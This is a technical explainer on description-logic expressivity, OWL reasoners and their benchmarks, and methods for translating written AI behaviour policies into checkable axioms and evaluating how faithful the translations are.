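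The method is also complete. If the finished list contains neither A ⊑ B nor A ⊑ ⊥, Baader, Brandt and Lutz use the list to construct a possible situation in which some A is not a B. So when a correct EL reasoner reports no conflict, none follows from the axioms. An author who stays in EL therefore does not have to accept the incomplete reasoning that Doyle and Patil recommended. *Moose* (2026) gives machine-checked Lean proofs that ELK's rules are correct and complete and that the number of pairs to record is at most the square of the number of descriptions in the ontology. The proofs cover the rules but not ELK's code.

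The bound no longer holds with inverse roles. In Baader's version for EL with inverse roles, the rules work on sets of names instead of single names, and k names form 2ᵏ sets. The rules use only sets that have already come up, which often prevents exponential growth but cannot always do so.

Nebel's warning about large hierarchies applies to EL too. Klinov and Parsia (2013), in *Consequence-based Reasoning for Lightweight Description Logics*, consider SNOMED CT, a medical vocabulary with about 300,000 terms. Testing every pair of terms for subsumption would take about 2.8 years at a millisecond per test. Completion rules avoid this because they derive only the subsumptions that hold, and Klinov and Parsia report that 99.9% of them do not. A policy is much smaller, and testing every pair of 200 classes at the same speed would take only 40 seconds. Size is therefore a weaker reason to write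 a policy in EL than the guarantee that the check will finish.

### How one "or" leaves EL

"Or" is harmless on the left of an axiom. "Whatever is an email or a chat message is a transmission" splits into one axiom about emails and another about chat messages, both of which are in EL. On the right it can't be split:

Transmission ⊑ Internal ⊔ External

If every transmission is internal or external, and the agent logs both kinds, then it logs every transmission. The completion rules cannot derive this because the list contains neither Transmission ⊑ Internal nor Transmission ⊑ External. A program has to reason by cases, as it does in FL, and twenty independent axioms with two alternatives each may produce over a million combinations.

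The axiom also makes it possible to express "not". The TBox in the earlier table of terms already states that nothing is both internal and external. Together with the new axiom, this makes the external transmissions exactly those that are not internal. Baader, Brandt and Lutz apply the same method to every class A. They introduce a class A′, state that everything is in A or A′, and rule out any overlap, so that A′ is equivalent to ¬A. A reasoner for EL with "or" could then solve the satisfiability problems of ALC, and subsumption becomes ExpTime-complete. A single axiom of the form A ⊑ B₁ ⊔ B₂ is enough to have this effect, because it applies separately to every member of A, and the rest of the ontology can require a great many members. A particular policy with one "or" may still be easy to check, but this is no longer guaranteed.

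Some constructors can express "or" indirectly. Suppose that every payment involves an officer who requests it and an officer who approves it. Either one officer does both, or at least two officers are involved. If the language includes "at least two", a policy can attach a different conclusion to each case, which has the same effect as an "or". Numeric comparisons can have this effect too. EL++ can express "the amount is more than 500", but if "at most 500" is also available, every amount satisfies one of the two conditions, and reasoning becomes ExpTime-hard.

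### What a policy author gives up in EL

For several of the missing constructors EL has a partial substitute:

| Wanted | Example | Closest thing in EL |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | a recipient who is not an employee | a class Outsider, disjoint from Employee |
| "or" in a conclusion | every transmission is internal or external | a broader class that contains both |
| "only" | all the recipients are employees | a range restriction, if it holds for every use of the role |
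| inverse role | "received" as the reverse of "sentTo" | a separate role with no logical link to the other |
| counting | at least two approvers | none |

Declaring two classes disjoint is a weaker substitute for "not" than it seems. In the earlier example of the forwarded file, the reasoner could detect the leak only because Cleo had to be either an employee or an outsider. If Outsider is only declared disjoint from Employee, Cleo may be neither, so an EL reasoner will not report the leak.

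A *range restriction* is an axiom that everything a role points to belongs to some class, for example that whoever receives an approval request is an employee. It is a special case of "only". *Pushing the EL Envelope Further*, by Baader, Brandt and Lutz, shows that EL++ stays tractable with range restrictions on one condition. If a chain of roles implies a role s, any range restriction on s must also hold for the last role in the chain. For example, if sentTo ∘ forwardedTo ⊑ reached and the range of reached is restricted to people, the range of forwardedTo must be too. Without this condition, subsumption becomes undecidable. The same paper proves that adding inverse or symmetric roles to EL makes subsumption ExpTime-complete.

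*A New Tractable Description Logic under Categorical Semantics* (Le Duc and Brieulle, 2025) weakens the missing constructors instead of leaving them out. It attributes the extra computation that "only" and "or" require to two inferences. One goes from "some r-filler is C" and "every r-filler is D" to "some r-filler is both C and D", and repeated use can produce a new description for every subset of the conditions. The other distributes "and" over "or". The paper's logic drops both inferences but still reports a contradiction when C and D are disjoint. In the example above, it can still conclude that the agent logs every transmission.

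The weakened logic checks conditions only in pairs, so it can miss a conflict among three. Suppose at least one reviewer of a payment must be an employee, every reviewer must come from outside the payments team, and every reviewer must have payment authority. If no employee outside the team has that authority, the three requirements conflict, although any two of them are compatible. Le Duc and Brieulle designed the logic for medical ontologies, and they note that the most widely used ones declare only pairs of classes disjoint. The logic is a poor choice for a safety policy, because conflicts among three rules are the ones people are likely to overlook.

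### QL and RL for checking single actions

A conflict check and a compliance check put different demands on a language. *The DL-Lite Family and Relations* (Artale, Calvanese and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes two measures of computational complexity. *Combined complexity* counts both the TBox and the facts as input, and matters while someone is still designing and testing an ontology. *Data complexity* treats the TBox as fixed and counts only the facts. It is the better measure for a company that has settled its policy and wants to check each outgoing email against a large store of records.

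QL is designed for answering queries over very large amounts of data and builds on DL-Lite, the family that Artale and colleagues analyse. In the core of the family, checking consistency is in NLogSpace, a class within polynomial time whose problems need very little memory. Query answering has the same data complexity as an ordinary database query, because a program can build the TBox into the query beforehand. If the TBox contains the axiom that every email is a transmission, a query for today's transmissions becomes a query for everything recorded today as a transmission or an email. An ordinary database can then answer it without a reasoner.

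Core DL-Lite keeps reasoning easy by limiting what an author can express. It can't express Axiom 4, because that axiom joins two conditions with "and", and one of them asks for a filler of a particular class. The "Horn" version of DL-Lite allows joined conditions, and its queries are just as easy to answer. Reasoning in the core also stays easy if an author can say either that one role implies another or that a role has at most one filler. But allowing both, with no limit on how they interact, makes checking consistency ExpTime-complete.

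RL is for rule engines, which apply if–then rules to known individuals. It suits a log in which every message, recipient and consent has its own entry, but not a rule that concludes some report must exist when the log has no entry for it yet.

### What chains of roles add in OWL 2 DL

OWL 2 DL has everything that EL leaves out, and its worst case is far beyond that of ALC. Kazakov, in *SRIQ and SROIQ are Harder than SHOIQ*, proved that reasoning in SROIQ is N2ExpTime-complete, one exponential above SHOIQ. The extra exponential comes from chains of roles. Take a role v₀ and the axioms

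vᵢ ∘ vᵢ ⊑ vᵢ₊₁ for i = 0, 1, …, n − 1.

Two steps of v₀ make one step of v₁, two steps of v₁ make one step of v₂, and so on, so vₙ spans 2ⁿ steps of v₀. Thirty such axioms give a role that spans more than a billion steps.

Kazakov uses the role vₙ to make a short ontology require an enormous situation. Even without the chain axioms, n class names can serve as the digits of a binary number, and a few more axioms can require a line of 2ⁿ objects, each numbered one higher than the last. Kazakov then treats each line as a single binary number with 2ⁿ digits, one for each object. Because vₙ leads from each object to the one in the same position in the next line, the axioms can compare the two lines digit by digit and require the second number to be one higher than the first. A sequence of lines can run through 2^(2ⁿ) values in this way, and a reasoner may have to determine whether such a situation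 is possible.

The same chain axioms are easy to handle in EL++, because its reasoning method only records which pairs of names a role links, and k names form at most k² pairs. In SROIQ, the chains interact with "only" and "not", and this interaction is enough to cause the extra exponential in reasoning time, even without counting, inverse roles or named individuals.

Krötzsch (2011) remarked that the second exponential tends to be small in practice, because complex chains were rare in the ontologies of the time. A policy author can also avoid it by not using complex chains. Transitive roles are still available, because SHOIQ already allows them without the extra exponential. For example, whatever someone forwards to Ben and Ben forwards to Cleo can count as forwarded to Cleo. If the author also keeps named individuals out of class descriptions, the policy fits in SHIQ, which is in ExpTime.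 It can then use "or", "not", "only", counting and inverse roles and stay in the same worst-case complexity class as ALC.

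## How HermiT and FaCT++ check consistency, and how fast they are

A policy that uses "or", "not" and "only" needs a reasoner that can go through cases. HermiT, FaCT++, Pellet and Konclude do this for OWL 2 DL. Each tries to build a situation that fits the ontology, and reports an inconsistency if every attempt fails.

### How other questions become consistency tests

To check message 17, the reasoner assumed the opposite of what it was testing and looked for a contradiction. When a question concerns whole classes, the reasoner first introduces an individual that the ontology does not mention. To test whether every A is a B, it assumes that this individual is an A and not a B. *A Novel Approach to Ontology Classification* (Glimm, Horrocks and colleagues, 2012) describes this standard method. To test whether a class is satisfiable, the reasoner assumes only that the new individual belongs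 to the class.

Questions about roles work the same way. Suppose the author wants to know whether the ontology implies that a payment never has more than one approver. The reasoner adds a payment with two approvers, states that the approvers are different, and tests for consistency. If there is no contradiction, such a payment is possible. According to *HermiT* (Glimm, Horrocks and colleagues, 2014), HermiT's core procedure can only test consistency, so the program converts every other question into a consistency test.

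### A tableau run, step by step

FaCT++ and Pellet use a *tableau* method. Baader and Sattler (2001), in *An Overview of Tableau Algorithms for Description Logics*, trace it to Schmidt-Schauß and Smolka's algorithm for ALC. The reasoner keeps a list of statements about individuals and extends it by five rules, given here as Motik, Shearer and Horrocks (2014) state them in *Hypertableau Reasoning for Description Logics*:

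| If there is | The reasoner adds |
|---|---|
| (C ⊓ D)(s) | C(s) and D(s) |
| (C ⊔ D)(s) | either C(s) or D(s), as a guess |
| (∃r.C)(s) | r(s, t) and C(t), for a new individual t |
| (∀r.C)(s) and r(s, t) | C(t) |
| an axiom C ⊑ D and any individual s | (¬C ⊔ D)(s) |

A *clash* occurs when the list contains both C(s) and ¬C(s) for some name C. The reasoner then *backtracks* by returning to an earlier guess, deleting everything that followed from it, and trying the other alternative.

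Take four axioms:

1. Transmission ⊑ Internal ⊔ External
2. Internal ⊑ Logged
3. External ⊑ ∃checkedBy.Officer
4. ∃checkedBy.Officer ⊑ Logged

In words, every transmission is internal or external, everything internal is logged, an officer checks everything external, and everything an officer checks is logged. To test whether it follows that every transmission is logged, the reasoner creates an individual t and adds the assertions Transmission(t) and ¬Logged(t).

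- Axiom 1 gives (¬Transmission ⊔ Internal ⊔ External)(t). The alternative ¬Transmission clashes with the assumption, so the reasoner guesses Internal(t).
- Axiom 2 gives (¬Internal ⊔ Logged)(t). Both alternatives clash, so the reasoner backtracks and tries External(t).
- Axiom 3 now requires an officer who checked t. The reasoner invents one, o, and adds checkedBy(t, o) and Officer(o).
- Axiom 4 gives (∀checkedBy.¬Officer ⊔ Logged)(t), because "no officer checked it" is the same as "everyone who checked it is not an officer". Logged clashes again. The other alternative adds ¬Officer(o), which clashes with Officer(o).

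No alternatives remain, so an unlogged transmission is impossible and the answer is yes.

If the author had left out axiom 4, the run would have ended without a clash, and the list would describe an external transmission that an officer checked and nobody logged. An author who expected every transmission to be logged could see from this example that the axioms allow an unlogged one.

Reasoners also reuse such results. In HermiT's finished list, t would be a transmission and external but not internal, so HermiT would not need a separate test to show that not every transmission is internal. Glimm and colleagues used this to arrange all of an ontology's classes in a hierarchy with far fewer tests, sometimes more than ten times as fast as the usual method.

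Practical reasoners backtrack selectively by recording which guesses each statement depends on. When a clash depends only on the guess that t is internal, the reasoner returns directly to that guess and skips any unrelated guesses it has made since.

### Blocking guarantees that the run ends

With the five rules alone, a run may never finish. Course slides from the University of Manchester give the example A ⊑ ∃r.A. A policy could contain an axiom like this if it required every log entry to have a backup that is itself a log entry. From one entry, the reasoner would create a backup, then a backup of that backup, and so on.

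*Blocking* prevents this. An individual's *label* is the set of descriptions that the list applies to it. The reasoner stops expanding a new individual if its label is a subset of an older individual's label, because whatever follows the older individual could also follow the new one. In the example, the backup and the original entry both have the label {LogEntry, ∃backup.LogEntry}, so the run ends there. All the descriptions come from the ontology, and k descriptions can form at most 2ᵏ labels, so a chain of new individuals must eventually produce one that is blocked.

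Inverse roles require a stricter condition, because they let facts about an individual affect the one before it in the chain. When they are present, HermiT compares two pairs of neighbouring individuals, including the roles that connect them.

HermiT compares a new individual with any older one, which Motik and colleagues call *anywhere blocking*, whereas earlier reasoners compared it only with those on the path leading to it. Suppose every review at level 1 requires a legal review and a technical review at level 2, each of these requires two reviews at level 3, and so on for twenty further levels. Earlier reasoners would find no match and would build a tree with over a million reviews at the bottom. HermiT expands one of the two reviews at each level and blocks the other, so it needs only about 40 new individuals.

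Disjunctions ("or") can delay blocking. With ten independent either–or conditions, an individual can have 1,024 different labels, and if the reasoner's guesses are unlucky, it may generate many of them before one repeats.

### How HermiT avoids some of the guessing

The last rule in the table adds an "or" for each combination of axiom and individual. In the example, four axioms and two individuals produce eight "or"s, although only axiom 1 involves a real choice. The extra guesses can take a great deal of computation.

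Motik and colleagues illustrate this with an axiom of the same form as ∃contains.Restricted ⊑ Restricted, which makes a folder restricted if it contains anything restricted. If 41 folders are nested one inside another, it is contradictory to say that the innermost is restricted and the outermost is not. For each folder, a plain tableau reasoner has to guess between "it contains nothing restricted" and "it is restricted". If it processes every second folder first, its guesses don't affect each other until late in the run. After each failure it has to go through the remaining combinations, and there may be around a million of them. The usual backtracking improvements do not help.

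HermiT uses a *hypertableau* method instead. It translates axioms into *clauses*, which have conditions to the left of an arrow and one or more alternatives to the right. The four axioms about transmissions become:

- Transmission(x) → Internal(x) ∨ External(x)
- Internal(x) → Logged(x)
- External(x) → (∃checkedBy.Officer)(x)
- checkedBy(x, y) ∧ Officer(y) → Logged(x)

HermiT applies a clause only when all its conditions are on the list. It guesses only when the clause has more than one alternative. Here, the only such guess is whether t is internal or external. The axiom about folders becomes contains(x, y) ∧ Restricted(y) → Restricted(x). Starting from the innermost folder, HermiT reaches the contradiction in 40 steps without guessing. If no clause of an ontology has more than one alternative, the ontology is called *Horn*, and HermiT never guesses on it.

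FaCT++ and Pellet reduce guessing by *absorption*, which rewrites axioms so that they apply to fewer individuals. For example, "every invoice is an email" then applies only to individuals that the list already classes as invoices. Some forms of absorption can deal with the folder axiom as well. But absorption relies on rules of thumb, and Motik and colleagues show that the result can depend on the order in which the program handles the parts of an axiom. One of their examples has the same form as this rule: if a message goes to a contractor, all its attachments must be cleared. Handled in one order, the rule needs no guessing; handled in the other, it does. HermiT always produces a clause with a single alternative:

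sentTo(x, y) ∧ Contractor(y) ∧ attaches(x, z) → Cleared(z)

HermiT's method also helps with counting rules. For "whatever at least two officers approve is cleared", a tableau reasoner has to branch on whether each approver is an officer. HermiT applies the rule only to approvers already derived to be officers. If there are two, it branches between clearing the item and treating the two as the same person.

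Large numbers in counting rules remain a problem. HermiT turns "at most two recipients" into a clause with three alternatives, because some pair among any three recipients must be identical. The clause for "at most 500 recipients" would need 125,250 alternatives. Motik and colleagues don't expect tableau reasoners to handle large numbers either.

### Six reasoners compared in 2023

*A Performance Evaluation of OWL 2 DL Reasoners* (Lam, Elvesaeter and Martin-Recuerda, 2023) compared HermiT, FaCT++, Pellet, Konclude, Openllet (based on Pellet) and JFact (a Java version of FaCT++). The time limit was 30 minutes per task for 1,920 ontologies from a 2015 competition and one hour for 21 very large biomedical ontologies. All the programs ran with their default settings.

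Lam and colleagues define one of the tasks, "consistency", as checking that every class can have a member. This is stricter than the usual definition and closer to what a policy author needs, because conflicting rules usually leave the ontology itself consistent.

Konclude and HermiT had the fewest failures when checking the consistency of the competition ontologies. JFact ran out of time most often. Pellet failed on 17% of the ontologies because it did not support their data types. Konclude was the fastest overall, although HermiT beat it on many small ontologies. The comparison somewhat favours Konclude, because it does most of the checking while it loads the ontology. When Lam and colleagues accounted for this on the very large ontologies, HermiT came out ahead.

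The programs ranked differently at classification. Konclude and HermiT again completed the most ontologies, but HermiT was slower than most of the other programs on the ontologies they completed. FaCT++ was the fastest on small ontologies. Lam and colleagues recommend HermiT mainly for applications that need only the consistency check.

Most of the reasoners failed at more than half of the tasks on the very large ontologies. Only Konclude completed every task on GALEN, a medical ontology whose axioms refer to each other in circles and force a tableau reasoner to build very large situations. Konclude ran out of memory on some other ontologies, but Lam and colleagues traced this to the library that connected it to their test program. The errors disappeared when they ran Konclude on its own.

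A company's policy would be much smaller than that. Even if each rule took four axioms, a policy of 200 rules would have 800 axioms, which would put it in Lam and colleagues' smallest group, ontologies with fewer than 1,000 axioms.

### Constructors matter more than size

A small ontology can still defeat a reasoner. Glimm and colleagues, who include HermiT's developers, timed classification by HermiT, Pellet and FaCT++ on 484 ontologies, with a limit of 30 minutes. These four are among the ones that at least one program found hard:

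| Ontology | Constructors | General axioms | HermiT | Pellet | FaCT++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMA-lite | EL | 121,709 | 18.2 s | 77.1 s | 35.9 s |
| Lipid | ALC with counting and inverse roles | 2,349 | timeout | 0.4 s | 1.1 s |
| AERO | most of OWL 2 DL | 460 | 0.4 s | timeout | 0.2 s |
| Roberts-family | most of OWL 2 DL | 239 | out of memory | timeout | 42.6 s |

The count of general axioms leaves out facts about individuals and statements about roles. Roberts-family has 85 statements about roles. All three programs classified FMA-lite, which has about 500 times as many general axioms as Roberts-family but uses only EL constructors. To keep a policy easy to check, an author should therefore focus more on which constructors it uses than on how many rules it has.

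Performance also depends on the reasoner and its settings. Pellet and FaCT++ classified the Lipid ontology in about a second, but HermiT failed because it had to merge large numbers of individuals, which it did not have to do on the other test ontologies. HermiT has an optional setting that makes it try to reuse existing individuals before creating new ones. This setting cut the time for the BAMS-simplified ontology from 297 seconds to 0.3, but raised the time for a large cancer vocabulary from 70 seconds to 753. It is off by default because its effect is hard to predict.

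At least one program still classified 464 of the 484 ontologies (96%) within half an hour, even though Glimm and colleagues had already excluded those too simple to be a useful test. This supports running overnight checks on policies written in an expressive language, though most of the test ontologies were biomedical and a policy may combine constructors differently. A company can improve its chances of getting an answer by running several reasoners at once, since only one that works correctly needs to finish.

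### Specialised reasoners for EL

If the policy stays within EL, the author can use ELK, which derives subsumptions by completion rules and never has to guess. Kazakov, Krötzsch and Simančík (2012) designed it to use several processor cores at once. *Logical Gene Ontology Annotations (GOAL)*, which translates descriptions of genes into OWL, gives average classification times over three runs:

| Reasoner | Time |
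|---|---|
| ELK | 2.7 s |
| CB | 32.2 s |
| Pellet | 40.8 s |
| HermiT | 62.3 s |

ELK was about 23 times as fast as HermiT. Waiting a minute matters to an author who wants to retest the policy after every edit, though not for an overnight check. ELK handles only EL, so an author can trust a result of "no conflict" only if the whole policy is in EL.

General reasoners can include a similar method. In Glimm and colleagues' tests, a version of GALEN restricted to EL constructors and role inclusions was too hard for both HermiT and FaCT++, but Pellet classified it in 21.8 seconds using a special procedure for such ontologies. Steigmiller, Liebig and Glimm (2014) describe Konclude, which is mainly a tableau reasoner but uses rules like ELK's to support the search.

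### Several well-known reasoners are no longer maintained

Abicht (2023), in *OWL Reasoners still useable in 2023*, reviewed 73 reasoners and counted an open-source program as maintained if its developers had been active within the previous three years. Twenty-eight were maintained, including Konclude, ELK, Openllet and JFact, but HermiT, FaCT++ and Pellet were not. FaCT++ was last changed in December 2017, and HermiT's website had disappeared. All three still worked and came with Protégé, a widely used program for editing ontologies.

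JFact is maintained, yet it had the worst results in Lam and colleagues' comparison. But a company that finds a fault in an abandoned reasoner may have to fix the fault itself. On the 2023 evidence, Konclude is the best main choice for a policy that needs OWL 2 DL. HermiT is still useful for checking Konclude's results, because it uses a different method and so is less likely to have the same faults.

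## Turning a written AI policy into axioms

Konclude and HermiT accept only axioms, but companies write their AI policies in prose or structured files, so someone has to translate the policy first. A reasoner will detect a translation mistake only if it causes a contradiction.

### Prose documents and Policy Cards

Frontier AI developers around the world have begun to publish documents that describe how their models should behave, according to *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026). One is OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company reorganised in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with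 the old and found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged. Instructions at the top level, "root", can come only from the Model Spec itself. Users can explicitly override "user-level" principles, and "guidelines" are weak defaults that can be overridden without anyone mentioning them.

Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026. The University of Oxford describes it as an 84-page document containing hard constraints, which are actions that Claude should refrain from, and considerations that it should weigh. Yuval Shany, in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, observes that many parts of the constitution are broad principles rather than clear-cut rules. Mowshowitz draws a similar contrast between OpenAI's Model Spec, which consists of rules of action, and the constitution, which emphasises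 character and virtue. A translator will therefore find more statements in the Model Spec that can be turned into axioms.

These texts also change often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record another revision of the Model Spec on August 18, ten weeks before the October one. Even a revision that doesn't change a rule's wording can affect a conflict check. In October, OpenAI moved the principle on controlling side effects from root to user level. Under the definition Xie and colleagues use, only rules of equal authority can be inconsistent, so the move changed which rules the principle can conflict with. A translation has to record each rule's level, and someone has to update it with every revision.

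Mavračić (2025) proposes a more structured format in *Policy Cards*. A Policy Card is a JSON file deployed alongside an agent. Each rule in it has a subject, an action, a resource, a condition and an effect, and the effect must be "allow", "deny" or "require_escalation". Exceptions include an approver's name, a justification and a time limit, such as 30 days. Other sections cover duties, logging and links to regulations.

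A program validates each card against a JSON Schema, which specifies the fields a file must have and the values they may take. Further checks make sure, for example, that a card does not expire before it takes effect, and that the company keeps its logs at least as long as the interval between reviews. Mavračić writes that these checks prevent logically inconsistent policies, but none of the checks listed compares the effect of one rule with that of another. A card with the following two rules would pass them all:

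| Field | Rule AR-01 | Rule AR-02 |
|---|---|---|
| subject | office agent | office agent |
| action | send | send |
| resource | customer record | customer record |
| condition | recipient is external | recipient is external |
| effect | allow | deny |

A simple program could find this clash by comparing the fields. It would miss the clash if the second condition were "recipient works elsewhere", because the schema accepts any text as a condition. Still, a Policy Card saves the translator some work because its author has already separated each rule's condition from its verdict.

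### Five steps from prose to axioms

A translator can proceed as follows:

1. List the actions, objects and parties that the policy mentions.
2. Choose one name for each, and write down in plain words what it covers.
3. State which classes contain others and which exclude each other.
4. Write each rule as a condition and a verdict.
5. Record everything in the policy that the axioms leave out.

The first two steps already raise questions that the authors of the policy may never have considered. Under R1 the office agent may email customers, and under R2 it must not send personal data outside the company. Both rules concern the same agent, so the vocabulary doesn't need a name for it, and the translator notes this under step 5. The other terms need decisions:

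| Words in the rules | Name | What the author has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| "email", "send" | Email, Transmission | whether every email counts as sending |
| "customers" | Customer | whether someone who only asked for a quote is a customer |
| "outside the company" | Outsider | whether a contractor with a company account is an outsider |
| "personal data" | PersonalData | whether R2 covers data about the recipient |
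| none | sentTo | whether people copied into an email are recipients |
| none | contains | whether an email contains a file that it only links to |

The most important question for this policy is whether R2 covers the recipient's own data. If it does, the agent is not allowed to send customers an order confirmation that includes their own address.

In step 3, the translator adds Email ⊑ Transmission. Without this axiom, a reasoner given only the fact that message 17 is an email cannot apply R2 to it. The translator also states that nobody is both an employee and an outsider. Adding that every customer is an outsider could then make the ontology inconsistent, because some employees may buy from the company. Any employee recorded as a customer in the ABox would be both an employee and an outsider.

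A false exclusion can also hide a conflict. Suppose the translator thinks of transmissions as file transfers and declares that nothing is both an email and a transmission. A conflict check looks for a situation in which R1 and R2 both apply. The declaration rules out any such situation, so the check finds no conflict. If an exclusion is missing, the reasoner may report conflicts in situations that can't occur.

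Step 4 gives R1 the condition "an email to a customer" and the verdict "permitted". R2 has the condition "a transmission to an outsider that contains personal data" and the verdict "forbidden". The vocabulary is enough to write both conditions as classes, but it doesn't determine the logical form of the verdicts.

Step 5 is easy to skip, and skipping it can change what a policy allows. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) translated policies for a system whose language cannot express conditions. Their program kept the conditions as comments, which the system ignores. Without the condition, "students can register" and "students cannot register after registration closes" appear to contradict each other. A permission without its condition also allows too much, so they tested a stricter version that left out conditional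 permissions. A prohibition is safer to keep without its condition than to leave out, because it then forbids too much instead of too little.

### What would make a translation correct

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes a criterion called *mutual entailment*: the text and the formal policy must agree on every decision. If N(s) is the verdict of the natural-language text in situation s, and P(s) the verdict of the formal policy, then

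N(s) = P(s) for every situation s that the system can reach.

A formal policy fails the criterion if it blocks a permitted email or lets a forbidden one through. Nobody can check the criterion directly, because the text is ambiguous and N(s) may have no definite value. The paper therefore breaks the problem into three open research questions: how to fix the meaning of the terms, how to restrict the text or the formal language so that comparisons become reliable, and how to put a limit on the disagreement that remains.

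An ontology can be consistent even when it leaves out parts of the policy. If a translator accidentally deleted every rule, the ontology would still be consistent. In a less obvious case, the translator writes R2 correctly and adds that customer records are personal data, but forgets to say that employees' home addresses are too. The reasoner finds no contradiction, and the agent can send an employee's home address to a supplier without breaking any axiom.

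Habib and colleagues report that structural tests rarely catch errors of this kind. For their earlier system, Text2NGAC, they planted errors of meaning in correct formal policies. In one type of error, a sentence lets a user see a patient's medical identifier, but the formal rule gives access to the whole record. Five tests, including one for rules that both allow and deny the same access, caught 9.2% of the planted errors.

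Formal proof doesn't guarantee that a formalized policy matches the written one either. In *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a specification of a policy in the proof language Lean, then programs that check an agent's steps, and then machine-checked proofs that the programs match the specification. The proofs make it unnecessary to inspect the programs, but a person still has to compare the specification with the policy. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) uses the database language Datalog to block forbidden actions, and states that its guarantee assumes the policy faithfully represents what the user intended.

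Even a faithful translation of a policy can be wrong if the policy's text is wrong. Bhat and colleagues tested agents on telecom support tasks whose policy allowed a data refill of "at most" 2 GB, although the tasks required exactly 2 GB. They found such gaps by reading a few records of what the agents did. After they added checks based on those records, the success rate rose from 42% to 71%.

### How accurately language models translate policies

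Language models have made translating policies cheap, and almost all of their output has the right form. *ActPlane* (2026), which enforces rules on agents through the operating system, reports that a model translated 607 policies into its rule language for about three cents each. All but two compiled on the first attempt, and those two on the second. This shows that the model could use the rule language, but it is little evidence that the rules match the policies.

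*Beyond Compilation* (2026) checked whether translations of mathematical statements into Lean compiled and, separately, whether they preserved the meaning. With its best-documented system, 87.2% of the translations compiled but only 57.7% passed the meaning check. Human reviewers attributed most of the difference to real translation errors. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), an August survey, found the same pattern in translations into temporal logic, a logic for statements about the order of events. Models wrote well-formed formulas more than 90% of the time, but no study of open-ended tasks had a semantic error rate below 10%.

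Habib and colleagues have since done better on a narrower task. They took 714 access-control sentences from four public datasets and had a language model fill in a fixed template for each one, stating who may, must or must not do what, to which resource and under which condition. A conventional program then compiled the templates into a formal policy. To measure fidelity, they compared each result with its original sentence without knowing which of several competing methods had produced it. Their own method was faithful for 95.7% of the sentences. Its results matched a human annotator's rules word for word only 30–64% of the time, depending on the dataset, because there is often more than one correct way to write a rule.

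An error rate of 4.3% would still put about nine errors into a policy of 200 one-sentence rules. The rate may be higher for AI policies, since Habib and colleagues translated access rules for ordinary computer systems. The template probably helped, since it prevented errors such as writing a rule whose subject was a resource. An ontology author could use a similar template with the names from step 2.

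In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) translated an 88-rule policy for AI agents that handle medical records, along with instructions and tool descriptions, into Cedar, an authorisation language from Amazon. One model wrote the Cedar rules. A conventional program checked them for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that could have no effect, and a second model judged whether they matched the original text. Earlier researchers had written guardrails by hand for only 23 of the policy's 88 rules.

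Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded runs of agents and counted how many the Cedar policy blocked. The policy blocked between 94% and 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record, even when the task was harmless. They take the high rates as evidence that the translation covers more of the policy than the handwritten guardrails did. Many of the blocks may well be correct, because one of the rules that fired most often requires confirmation before any change. But a policy that forbade all changes would have blocked 100% of these runs, so a block rate can't establish that a translation is faithful.

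### Finding mistranslations

A translator can test the axioms on cases whose verdict is already known. These are four for R2:

| Case | Does R2 apply? | Mistake that the case would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| an email to an outside customer with another customer's phone number | yes | emails don't count as transmissions |
| a chat message to a supplier with an employee's home address | yes | only customer records count as personal data |
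| an email to an outside customer with only the opening hours | no | R2 forbids all email to outsiders |
| an email between employees with a customer's phone number | no | R2 ignores who receives the message |

The email with the opening hours differs from the first case only in its content, and the email between employees differs only in who receives it, so a faulty axiom is easier to locate. Under the open-world assumption, the reasoner usually can't prove that R2 does *not* apply, since the email might have another recipient that nobody recorded. When the expected answer is "no", the test therefore succeeds if the reasoner can't derive that R2 applies.

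Someone other than the translator should write the test cases, working from the policy and not from the axioms. A translator who has misread R2 will probably expect the wrong verdicts too. To check whether there are enough cases, the company can plant errors as Habib and colleagues did, changing one axiom at a time and rerunning the tests. If no test fails, either the change makes no difference to the policy or the list is missing a case.

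Reasoners can help find one type of translation mistake. If the class of situations that a rule covers is unsatisfiable, the rule can never apply, and the translation is almost certainly wrong. This check would reveal the false exclusion between emails and transmissions if another rule applied specifically to emails that are transmissions.

Another check is to turn the axioms back into prose and compare the result with the original. In Habib and colleagues' version, the program writes each formal rule as an English sentence, and a language model checks whether the source sentence states that rule. A few fixed tests look for errors that the model can't detect. Together, the model and the tests flagged 10.5% of the sentences for human review and caught 26 of the 31 errors. If reviewers corrected those 26, five errors would remain in 714 sentences, equivalent to one or two in a policy of 200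 rules. About two thirds of the flagged sentences were correct and didn't need review.

Back-translation is less likely to reveal a mistake in the vocabulary. The class ∃contains.PersonalData becomes "contains personal data", which matches R2 exactly, even if the TBox doesn't classify home addresses as personal data. The translator should also turn the axioms about each name into prose and ask somebody who knows the company's data what is missing.

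### Rules that call for judgement

Some clauses have no condition that a translator could write down. In OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that it wants models to exercise good judgement in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address. Five clauses from the October 2026 version, as Mowshowitz and Newsroom America summarise them, show how far axioms can go:

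| Clause | What axioms can express | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Only the Model Spec gives root-level instructions. | all of it | nothing |
| Users can explicitly override user-level principles. | a principle gives way when there is a recorded override | whether the user's words amount to an override |
| The model should not get around a prohibition by delegation or indirect action. | a task that the model delegates counts as its own | which other actions count as indirect |
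| It should seek clarification as needed. | nothing useful | when clarification is needed |
| It should follow relevant social and professional norms. | nothing useful | which norms are relevant and what they require |

The clauses about who may instruct the model are the easiest to translate, and those about how to treat people are the hardest. Claude's constitution has a similar division between hard constraints and considerations to be weighed. A hard constraint determines the decision whenever it applies, so a translator can at least try to state its condition. That isn't true of a consideration, because the decision also depends on what it is weighed against.

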